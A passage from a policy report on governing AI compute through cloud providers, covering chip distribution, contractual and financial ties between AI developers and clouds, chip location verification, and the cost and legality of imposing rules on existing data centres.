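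Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 already have commercial technology behind them, but he rated none adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Controls inside a model are also weak against someone who can retrain it, although a provider can still suspend that person's account. Overseeing inference at cloud providers looks most useful for large commercial services, whose operators have a business to protect. It would do little about a determined group with one copy of an open-weight model.

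### Where the machines are

Governments can most easily enforce rules on data centres in their own territory. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a study led from the Oxford Internet Institute, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins examined which governments have any. In October 2023 they counted the "cloud regions" (groups of linked data centres near one city) of six large providers: AWS, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They also recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region.

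They found 187 regions in 39 countries, so most countries had none. Only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the AI chips they looked for. China had 27 of these regions, the United States 22 and the rest of the world 52. The newest chip, the H100, was available in eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Fifteen countries other than China and the United States had its 2020 predecessor, the A100. Another 13, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, had nothing newer than the V100, from 2017.

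Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North" and those whose chips are better suited to running finished models the "Compute South". Countries with no public cloud AI chips are "Compute Deserts".

The census counted regions, not chips, so a region with a few H100s counted the same as one with thousands. It also left out Google's TPUs and private clusters like Meta's. None of the ten experts interviewed for it could or would give quantities, but most agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type. If so, chips were more concentrated in the United States than the census shows. Their distribution has also changed since 2023. Malaysia had a single region with V100s that year, and by November 2026 BIS was worried enough about advanced chips passing through the country to require a licence for them.

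States that host little computing power would gain little from rules on compute. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that such rules might have helped governments that have neither developers like those in the United States nor a market as important as the EU's, but most of those governments have no machines to regulate either. A Compute South country could set conditions for running models on its territory but would have little say over their training. A Compute Desert would have to regulate the AI products sold to its citizens or rely on the rules of the country where the machines are. It could pass a law about data centres abroad, but it would be difficult to enforce and the host country might object.

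The American government is in a different position because American companies own so much of the capacity, including capacity abroad. Both it and the Malaysian government can give Amazon orders about a data centre in Malaysia.

### Would customers leave?

No law yet makes providers refuse customers on safety grounds, so there is no direct evidence of how customers would respond. The closest case is Chinese companies renting chips abroad after the United States stopped them from buying the same chips. It shows that customers will go abroad for computing power if they have a strong enough reason, and these companies had a very strong one. An American developer that only had to register would have far less to gain by leaving. If it had to wait months for a safety test before each large run, it might consider leaving.

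A developer that wanted to avoid the rules would need another source of computing power. A federal law could bind American cloud companies in every country where they operate. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle alone own about 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the law could also cover CoreWeave, SpaceX and other smaller American suppliers. The remaining suppliers have little spare capacity. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. On Epoch AI's list of the largest sites, the record for computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a country that wanted to attract frontier developers would have to keep building at that pace. A developer that stayed an American company would also still have to obey American laws on developers.

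Moving to another provider in the same country is much easier. OpenAI and Anthropic each have at least five suppliers, including some that few people would call hyperscalers. If a law covered only the biggest clouds or a single state, developers could use a provider or location outside its scope for their next large cluster. Anthropic, for example, is a Californian company that already uses machines in Indiana and Tennessee. A rule that applied to every operator of a cluster above a certain size would leave developers with fewer alternatives.

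The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of what existed at the end of the year was less than a year old. At that rate, a developer that disliked a new rule could keep its existing clusters where they were and still have most of its capacity elsewhere within about a year, if it could find a supplier. Developers can also divide training among several sites or suppliers, so a regulator that checked each provider's records separately could miss a run whose total computation exceeded the threshold.

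## What ties AI developers and cloud providers to each other?

A developer that wants to place its next large cluster with a less demanding supplier has to consider its existing ties to its current suppliers. Its engineers have written software for particular chips and stored data in particular places, and it has committed to spending fixed sums for years ahead. Its suppliers may own some of its shares or take part of its revenue. Buildings and electricity have also been reserved for it. The best-documented cases are Anthropic with Amazon and OpenAI with Microsoft. Anthropic's is clearer because it had to disclose its commitments when it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and OpenAI has made no such filing.

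### Software and data

Software that runs well on one make of chip usually runs badly on another, or not at all. Developers write the most heavily used parts of their training software, called kernels, for a particular chip, and arrange each calculation to suit that chip's memory. They also divide a model among thousands of chips according to how those chips connect. To switch to another make, engineers have to rewrite the kernels, divide the model differently and check that it still gives the same answers.

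Anthropic had trouble with that last step in 2025. In September it published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One was a wrong setting on its TPU servers, which sometimes made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Another was in the compiler, which translates software into instructions for the TPU.

Amazon's April 2026 agreement with Anthropic gives Anthropic a reason to keep writing software for Amazon's chips. According to Amazon, the agreement covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, with the right to buy later generations, and up to five gigawatts of capacity. That is about three and a half times the power Anthropic was thought to be using at the end of 2025. Anthropic's commitment to buy Trainium is not exclusive, and in October it was still using Google, Nvidia and AMD chips as well, though The Next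 Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* describes the deal as locking Anthropic into Trainium.

Data is a fairly weak tie, at least for text, because it is inexpensive to move. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, which would fill about 68 terabytes at four bytes of text per token. AWS's standard charge for sending data out to the internet has long been between 5 and 9 cents a gigabyte in the United States, depending on the amount, so moving the whole collection would cost about $5,600. A connection of 100 gigabits a second could transfer it in an hour and a half. Moving a 100-petabyte video library would cost about $5 million and take three months on the same connection. Even $5 million is a small sum for Anthropic, which was spending ten times as much on compute every day in the first half of 2026.

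### Spending commitments

Anthropic's contracts with the three large clouds require minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines. Sean (2026) took the figures below from the amended filing of 2 November and calculated the yearly averages in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
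| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. If it moved half its planned work at Amazon to another cloud and used only $55 billion of Amazon's computing by 2036, it would still owe Amazon the other $55 billion, on top of whatever the new supplier charged.

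According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it. Anthropic can also cancel the parts of its Microsoft deal that cover capacity Microsoft fails to deliver, but otherwise it has to keep paying.

These minimums make up less than a third of what Anthropic has promised to pay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's customers have made few such commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut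 back or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic accepts these terms partly because the alternative is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill for the quarter. It says this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its long contracts, and it gave this as one of the two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss that quarter, after a profit the quarter before. The long contracts tie up much more of Anthropic's future spending than of its present spending. In the year from October 2026, it has $69.8 billion of commitments to pay, nearly 1.8 times its annual compute spending at the third quarter's rate.

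OpenAI promised in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure. AIStockWire, which tracks such deals, counts $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts, slightly more than it counts for Anthropic. It finds no published cancellation terms for most of the OpenAI contracts, so nobody outside the companies can tell how firmly OpenAI is bound, or whether the $250 billion commitment is as binding as Anthropic's minimums.

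### Shares, loans and revenue

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) conducted the main official study of these partnerships. In January 2024 it issued 6(b) orders, which require companies to provide information, to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a report published a year later, FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships Amazon and Google each had with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained equity or a share of revenue, along with certain rights to consultation, control or exclusive use.

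The FTC staff also found that developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. If a cloud company invests $5 billion on these terms, much of the money comes back as payment for computing, and the company keeps its shares as well. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers and could give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that others lack. Because much of the evidence was confidential, the staff described most terms without giving figures, so their report is better evidence that the terms existed than of how much each one mattered.

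Anthropic now gives similar warnings to its own prospective shareholders. According to the risk factors quoted by Forlini, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could "gain insight" into Anthropic's business that helps them compete with it. A safety rule that made these companies collect more data about their customers' machines would increase the second risk.

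By the end of 2024 Amazon had agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money. Other investors had recently bought in at a valuation of $380 billion, and some were offering to invest at more than $800 billion. So Amazon got Anthropic shares cheaply while Anthropic was promising to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud.

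The later payments depend on milestones. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), exhibits to the filing tie Amazon's money to units of computing capacity and let Google tie $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the thresholds. These terms give both investors an interest in Anthropic's growth and make some of its funding depend on taking more computing capacity or earning more revenue.

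Neither investor gets ordinary control in return. The agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12%, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. Amazon therefore can't use its shares to make Anthropic adopt a safety policy. Any such influence would come from the computing and funding it provides.

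Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a stake then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a source quoted by Quartz (2026). Until April 2026, those payments were to stop once a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. The two companies then agreed that the payments would continue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft therefore no longer stands to lose this income if a model is found to be too capable, which removes one conflict of interest if it ever has to help check OpenAI's models.

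Public filings give an incomplete picture of the ties between AI developers and cloud providers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings during the year and counted 18 relationships, but both sides named each other in only four. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. A regulator would need the power to ask for the contracts to find out how much a provider depended on a customer.

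### Buildings and power

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic secures computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it is available. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. The leases begin between 2026 and 2028. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment.

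Other companies pay for the data centres, and they can borrow the money because Anthropic has promised to rent the buildings. A shopping-centre developer borrows in the same way by showing a bank a large department store's lease. The lender depends on the tenant's ability to pay, so a rule that forced Anthropic to stop using a site for a long time would also worry the site's owner and the owner's bank.

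The longest commitments are for electricity. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre arrangements run for 20 years, with payments that rise annually, while its chip leases from Broadcom last only five. A few planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators, and Anthropic must pay for the fuel there, with no cap on the cost.

An AI developer's physical tie is mostly to the data center site. A building with power and cooling can often house a different make of chip, and Anthropic's stated strategy is to secure buildings early and leave the larger spending on chips until later. This gives it some freedom to change chip suppliers but much less to change sites, which is one reason rules introduced after construction can be expensive.

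### How often customers switch

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent nearly two years investigating cloud services and published its final decision in July 2025. It collected data and internal documents from the providers and took evidence from their customers. AWS and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of UK customers' spending on infrastructure as a service, and fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year.

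The CMA found obstacles to switching as well as a low switching rate, which alone could mean that customers were content. Providers charged "egress fees" for moving data out, and technical differences between clouds meant that customers had to retrain staff and rebuild their software. The CMA concluded that both features harmed competition, but did not reach that conclusion about discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. The inquiry recommended that the CMA use its newer powers over digital markets to investigate AWS and Microsoft, which could lead to specific duties for each of them.

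These findings describe ordinary customers, such as a retailer with hundreds of programs and years of records on one cloud. A frontier developer runs fewer but much larger computing jobs, and has hundreds of skilled engineers and enough money to pay the fees, so the 1% figure is not an estimate of how likely OpenAI or Anthropic is to move.

European law has tried to make switching easier. The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, lets a customer leave a cloud provider on no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must also help a customer who rents raw machines to get comparable results from the new service. From 12 January 2027 it may no longer charge for the switch, which includes the fee for taking the data out. (AWS, Google and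 Microsoft had already begun in 2024 to waive that fee for customers who left altogether.)

The Data Act does much less about the ties that matter most to a large AI developer. It still allows fixed-term contracts and proportionate penalties for ending them early, so a commitment to spend billions could still be binding despite the right to switch. Providers also can't be expected to rewrite a customer's kernels for a competitor's chips. The act protects customers in the EU, so it would help a European developer more than an American company renting machines in Indiana.

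### Have the largest developers been locked in?

OpenAI's history is the best evidence that a developer can loosen these ties. Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up that exclusivity for new capacity but kept a right of first refusal, which let it match a rival's offer before OpenAI accepted it. Microsoft gave up this right too in October 2025, in the restructuring that included the $250 billion Azure commitment.

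Microsoft had an exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models until 27 April 2026, when the two companies ended it, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling the models. According to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, Microsoft is still OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" and has a licence to its technology until 2032, which is no longer exclusive. New OpenAI products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to.

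By then OpenAI had already turned to Amazon. According to the news site Index.vn, Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded an existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI also planned to use two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, slightly more than all of OpenAI's data centres were drawing at the end of 2025. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, notes that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action.

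After depending on Microsoft's cloud for more than five years, OpenAI added a second make of chip and several new suppliers within about 15 months. It also stayed with Microsoft and promised to spend $250 billion there. Anthropic similarly added large contracts with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX while continuing to describe Amazon as its main cloud provider and training partner. Developers therefore seem to be locked in to paying for the clusters they have already ordered, though they can go elsewhere for the next one.

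A developer can also reduce its dependence on cloud providers by building its own sites, but the money for them may come from the same companies. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Forlini lists Google and Amazon as other potential sources of financing, at $20 billion and $15 billion. Anthropic would then depend less on renting from its competitors and more on borrowing from them and from a chip supplier.

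### What dependence does to enforcement

The ties strengthen a safety condition when the developer needs the particular machines that the provider might withhold. Anthropic can't replace several gigawatts of computing capacity at short notice, and in the meantime it would probably still owe minimum payments to its other suppliers. If a provider withheld machines because Anthropic had failed to register a training run, for example, Anthropic would lose far more than it could save by not registering. But no single provider could stop all its work, because the $276.2 billion it has promised the three large clouds is split between Google (44%), Amazon (40%) and Microsoft (16%).

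Long contracts also limit what a provider can demand on its own. If Amazon wanted to make independent safety tests a condition of service and its current contract with Anthropic didn't allow for it, Anthropic could refuse until 2036. Microsoft and Google might have to wait until 2033. A law could impose the condition sooner, and the provider could then point to the law if a customer complained that it had changed the deal.

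Cloud providers also depend on AI developers. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog of roughly $625 billion, which is contracted business not yet counted as revenue. Anthropic's minimum alone equals about 19% of AWS's backlog of $578 billion at the end of September. If all of OpenAI's $138 billion with Amazon is also in that backlog, the two developers make up about 43% of it. According to AIStockWire, all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in signed AI contracts comes from OpenAI.

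A temporary suspension would put less than these totals at risk. If a regulator ordered AWS to stop Anthropic's work for 90 days, Anthropic's minimum payments for that period would come to $2.7 billion at the average rate. If the contract still required Anthropic to pay, Amazon would lose little rent. But if the suspension counted as a material breach by Amazon, Anthropic might be able to end the contract, and Amazon could lose most of $110 billion by obeying the order. A provider would need protection from lawsuits, and that protection should also stop the customer from cancelling because of the suspension. The law should also settle who pays for the idle machines.

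Amazon's shares in Anthropic might be the larger concern. They were worth $92.5 billion in Amazon's June 2026 accounts, according to the investment site INDmoney. A 3% fall would cost Amazon about as much as losing the 90 days of payments, and news that a regulator had halted Anthropic's training could easily cause a larger fall. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one earlier quarter, mainly on its Anthropic stock. That gain is larger than Anthropic's average annual minimum payment.

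A cloud provider that strictly enforced a voluntary safety policy would also risk losing future orders to a more lenient competitor. Anthropic can't easily get out of its existing contract minimums, but it is still ordering new capacity from several companies and can choose whichever causes it the least trouble.

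## Why do requirements cost more once the data centres are built?

Anthropic reserves its computing capacity a year or more ahead, so companies are already designing or building many of the data centres where it will train models in 2027 and 2028. A government that wants stronger walls, a separate network or a different chip in those buildings can still get them by having the drawings and purchase orders changed. After a site opens, its owner has to alter working machinery to make the same changes, and may earn nothing from it during the work.

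### How early choices harden

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is visible, so many people depend on the technology that "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). One of his examples was the car. Its makers could have changed its design without much trouble in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

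The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only after companies have put it into products and spread it widely. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they could later reverse or correct at low cost, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

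The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in a 1989 paper how an early choice can become hard to reverse even if nobody planned it. In his model, two technologies compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose half of all buyers value technology A at 5 points more than B, the other half value B at 5 points more than A, and every earlier sale adds 0.1 points to a technology's value. At first, buyers follow their own tastes. But if chance gives A a lead of more than 50 sales, every later buyer chooses A, including those who would have preferred B. Arthur's examples included the light-water reactor, which became the standard in American nuclear power after the US Navy chose it for submarines.

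Data-centre operators have similar reasons to choose the usual design. Suppliers stock the parts for it, engineers know how to run it, and monitoring software already works with it. An operator who wanted an unusually secure layout would have less of this support, and each new site built to the standard plan increases the difference. Arthur's model explains why an industry keeps a design, but it doesn't measure the cost of altering a particular building.

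Collingridge's dilemma also applies better to some safety requirements than to others. Governments already know why they might want records of large training runs or better protection for model weights, so they learn little by waiting, and the cost rises. But nobody has a proven method that a cloud provider could use to check what a model can do. A government that required such a check today might make the industry build a bad method into thousands of machines.

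### Adding up a late rule

If a rule is introduced after a data centre is built, the operator may have to pay for changing or replacing equipment, compensating customers whose contracts it can't fulfil, and going to court. It may also lose income while machines are idle during the work.

The cost of idle time is the easiest of these to calculate. A rule that forced an operator to shut down 100,000 H100 chips for two weeks would idle them for 33.6 million chip-hours. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals from newer clouds stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The operator would lose about $92 million in rent at that price, or $119 million at the median advertised price of $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the newer B200 at $9.52 an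 hour in late November, so shutting down 100,000 of those for two weeks would lose the operator about $320 million.

These sums are illustrations. No existing proposal calls for a two-week shutdown of a whole site, and large developers on long contracts pay less than the short-term price. An operator could also do the work in stages. If each H100 were offline for only one day, the lost rent would be $6.6 million, whether the operator took the machines offline all at once or a few at a time. Staging is harder when one training run uses the whole cluster, because the run needs spare machines or has to stop. An operator who did the same work before opening would lose no rent, unless the work delayed the opening.

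Equipment costs vary much more. A new program for checking customers needs no new machines. If a rule made the chips unusable and replacements cost $30,000 each, replacing 100,000 of them would cost the operator $3 billion, more than 30 times the rent lost in the two-week example.

The costs of broken contracts and lawsuits are harder to estimate. An operator that can't deliver promised machines may owe its customer a refund or damages, and the customer may be able to cancel. Lawyers' fees are small compared with the cost of a large cluster, but a lawsuit can leave operators unsure for years which design to build.

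### Requirements that age well and badly

The table sorts the main kinds of requirement by what an operator would have to change.

| Requirement | What changes | Adding it to a running site |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers, check a register, keep usage records | Software and office procedures | Costs about the same as at a new site |
| Collect readings of power, chip use and network traffic | Monitoring software, perhaps some meters | Usually cheap, though customers may object |
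| Separate one customer's network and control system from the rest | Switches, cables and management software | Possible, with some machines offline |
| Strengthen physical security | Guards and cameras, or walls and rooms | Easy for guards and cameras, hard for walls and rooms |
| Put a tamper-resistant meter or licence check inside the chip | The chip's design | Requires new chips |

The cost of customer checks and record keeping hardly depends on the age of the data centre. A provider can ask existing customers who owns them, and its billing system already counts the machines they use. Delay still loses information, because a provider can't recover readings it never stored. If an accident in 2029 led investigators back to a training run in 2027, a record-keeping law passed in 2028 wouldn't help them.

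Separate networks are harder to add later. To give one customer its own control network, an operator may have to run new cables to every rack and move machines to new switches. This work is routine during construction but disruptive afterwards. For physical security, an operator can hire guards at any time, but a room shielded against stray radio signals has to fit the building around it.

### Checking where a chip is

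Proposals for verifying the location of AI chips show how much the cost of adding a rule late depends on whether it can be implemented with software alone. These proposals are meant to enforce export controls by catching smugglers. Location checks don't test the safety of the model a chip is training, but a safety rule built into chips would raise many of the same engineering problems.

The leading method uses the speed of light. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip by fibre means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cautious inspector would allow 1,500 kilometres in case the signal went by radio, which is faster. A smuggler can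 make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key and having another machine answer.

Operators can add location verification to many existing chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap. Ansari reports an estimate of less than $1 million over several years to set up and maintain a network of several dozen landmark servers. He adds that the H100 already has protected hardware that could sign the chip's replies to these servers.

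In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, about his team's comparison of methods for tracking chips. The team judged that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise said that timed signals still had serious limitations, and recommended using inspections to follow up the leads from those signals.

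In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that staff of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

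Nvidia gave Foster's account some support on 30 November, when it announced that it would require AI clouds outside the United States, other than the hyperscalers, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia describes the software as a secure way to verify where its products are and who has them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it already monitors more than 100,000 chips in use. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt the software if that helped customers get approval for chips. He was more worried about the time honest customers would lose to another layer of checks.

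Congress has tried to keep the requirement to what existing technology can meet. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a version of the bill to the annual defence act. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism could be inspections, written confirmation by a trusted company or timed signals. The department could not require a mechanism such as a kill switch, or a location check that needed physical changes to the chip. The requirements also would not apply to chips in the United States, where AWS and Microsoft host much of the computing for frontier developers. In mid-November, senators were still considering the bill and two others on chip security for the defence act.

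Under this version, a chip that stayed in the same foreign data centre would not need the new mechanism, although the Commerce Department could check its location and owner. The department might later require stronger mechanisms, with up to two years to assess them and up to two more to impose them, again for chips that companies exported or moved afterwards.

Cost estimates leave out most of what industry would pay. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) projects government spending of $12 million by 2031, on the equivalent of ten extra staff. It excludes what exporters would spend to meet the conditions of an export licence, because federal accounting rules don't treat those conditions as a mandate on companies.

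Ansari considers a meter that uses the H100 chip's existing counters the weakest option against a dishonest operator, who can reach the counters through the chip's built-in software. He also describes a proposal for 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip, each of which would stop part of it from working unless the owner kept renewing a digital licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. A chip maker could fit them into a new design but could not add them to a finished chip.

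By one estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and the new chips would need four more years to become widespread. If a government decided in 2027 to require these controls, the chips might not be widespread until some time between 2032 and 2035.

### Two American programmes that paid for old equipment

In the early 1990s, the FBI worried that digital telephone exchanges would make court-approved wiretaps impossible. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA, which required phone companies to be able to carry out such taps. Companies had to pay for changes to most equipment they installed after 1 January 1995. For older equipment, the government could pay the reasonable cost of an upgrade. If it chose not to, the law treated the equipment as compliant until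 the company replaced or substantially upgraded it.

Congress authorised $500 million for the upgrades, and the FBI spent much of it on software licences from the makers of the exchanges. Even with this money, progress was slow. Industry and the FBI argued over the technical standard, and regulators moved the original 1998 deadline several times. In 2004 the Justice Department's inspector general reported an FBI estimate that phone companies had activated the software on only 10 to 20% of landline exchanges, compared with about 90% of newer mobile exchanges and 50% of older ones.

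The wiretap systems also became a target. In 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into American phone companies and copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. A monitoring system for AI training could attract the same kind of attacker.

CALEA is a poor guide to cloud computing in some respects. Telephone exchanges could stay in service for decades, which AI chips rarely will. The FBI also knew what it wanted the equipment to do because it had long been tapping phones, whereas a regulator that wanted data centres to "support AI safety" would still have to work out what to ask for. The date rule is easier to apply to data centres, since a government could make operators pay for features in new clusters and either fund or postpone the same features in old ones.

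Congress later wanted some equipment removed from American networks altogether. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, signed in March 2020, set up a fund to help smaller phone and internet companies remove equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which officials feared China could use for spying or sabotage. That September, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used figures from companies to estimate the cost of replacement at about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion in December.

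The money fell far short of the $4.98 billion in costs that the FCC had accepted as reasonable by 2022, partly because Congress had allowed larger companies to apply. The FCC could pay each applicant only about 40% of its approved costs. Many asked for more time because they couldn't afford to finish, and some Chinese equipment remained in use while they waited. In December 2024, nearly five years after the act, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The final cost was about 2.7 times the first estimate.

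The comparison with AI clouds fails mainly because the equipment's owners and its faults were different. Many recipients were rural companies with little money, whereas Amazon and Microsoft could pay for large changes themselves. Because officials distrusted the manufacturer, no repair would satisfy them. Few safety rules would require an operator to scrap every chip. But a rule requiring a meter inside each chip, including chips in existing clusters, would be the same kind of replacement programme. The FCC's experience suggests that the first cost estimate for such a rule might be much too low.

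### What the law allows, and who pays

American law gives companies no general right to keep the rules that applied when they built. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court said that courts presume a law is not retroactive unless Congress clearly makes it so. But the Court counted a law as retroactive only if it attaches new legal consequences to things people have already done. A fine for having trained a model without a licence before the law required one would be retroactive, but a rule about how an operator may use its data centre from next year usually isn't, even if the data centre is old.

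Federal agencies have less freedom than Congress to make retroactive rules. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency can't make them unless Congress has expressly given it that power. BIS's November rule mostly avoids this problem because it mainly regulates future service, though penalties for earlier rentals would be easier to challenge.

Congress can even impose costs for past conduct if it has a rational reason. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Court let it make coal companies compensate miners with lung disease who had already left the industry. The Court set a limit in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), ruling five to four that a 1992 law could not make a company that had stopped mining coal in 1965 pay $50 million to $100 million for retired miners' health care. An operator that was still renting out AI chips when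 a rule took effect would have a much weaker complaint.

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes far enough. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested and the character of the government's action. In that case, the city had stopped the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building a tower above it, and the owners lost because they could still run the station profitably. A data centre operator that had to add a control network could likewise still rent out its machines, so it would have a weaker claim than an operator whose whole site became unusable.

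Ownership of the added equipment can matter too. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Court found a taking when New York made landlords let a cable television company attach its own equipment to their buildings, even though it took up very little space. The Court distinguished this from requiring landlords to install things they would own, such as smoke detectors. A law that made a cloud provider buy and run its own power meters would therefore be less open to a takings challenge than one that let an inspector permanently attach government meters.

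The Constitution also forbids state legislatures to impair contracts, though courts allow many exceptions for reasonable laws with a public purpose. In *Energy Reserves Group v. Kansas Power & Light* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a state price limit that reduced what a gas supplier could charge under an existing contract. The gas industry was already heavily regulated, and the contract said it was subject to present and future law.

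Such wording is a simple change-of-law clause. Companies often put more detailed ones in long-term contracts for electricity, construction and leased buildings. The clause may let the supplier raise its price when a new law raises its costs, split those costs between the two sides, or let either side end the contract if the law makes it impossible to perform. Without such a clause, the supplier generally has to deliver at the agreed price. Courts may excuse it from an obligation that has become illegal, but seldom from one that has only become more expensive.

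Suppose a provider signs a ten-year contract, and after three years a new rule adds $100 million a year to the cost of serving that customer. If the contract has no clause for passing on such costs, the provider pays $700 million over the remaining seven years and has a strong reason to fight the rule. If a clause passes on the full cost, the customer has a strong reason to fight the rule, and the provider has little incentive to keep the cost of compliance down. A clause that splits the cost gives both sides a reason to look for savings. Companies can also price in a rule they expect, so a government should meet less resistance if it announces its plans before they sign.

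### Does fast growth make the problem go away?

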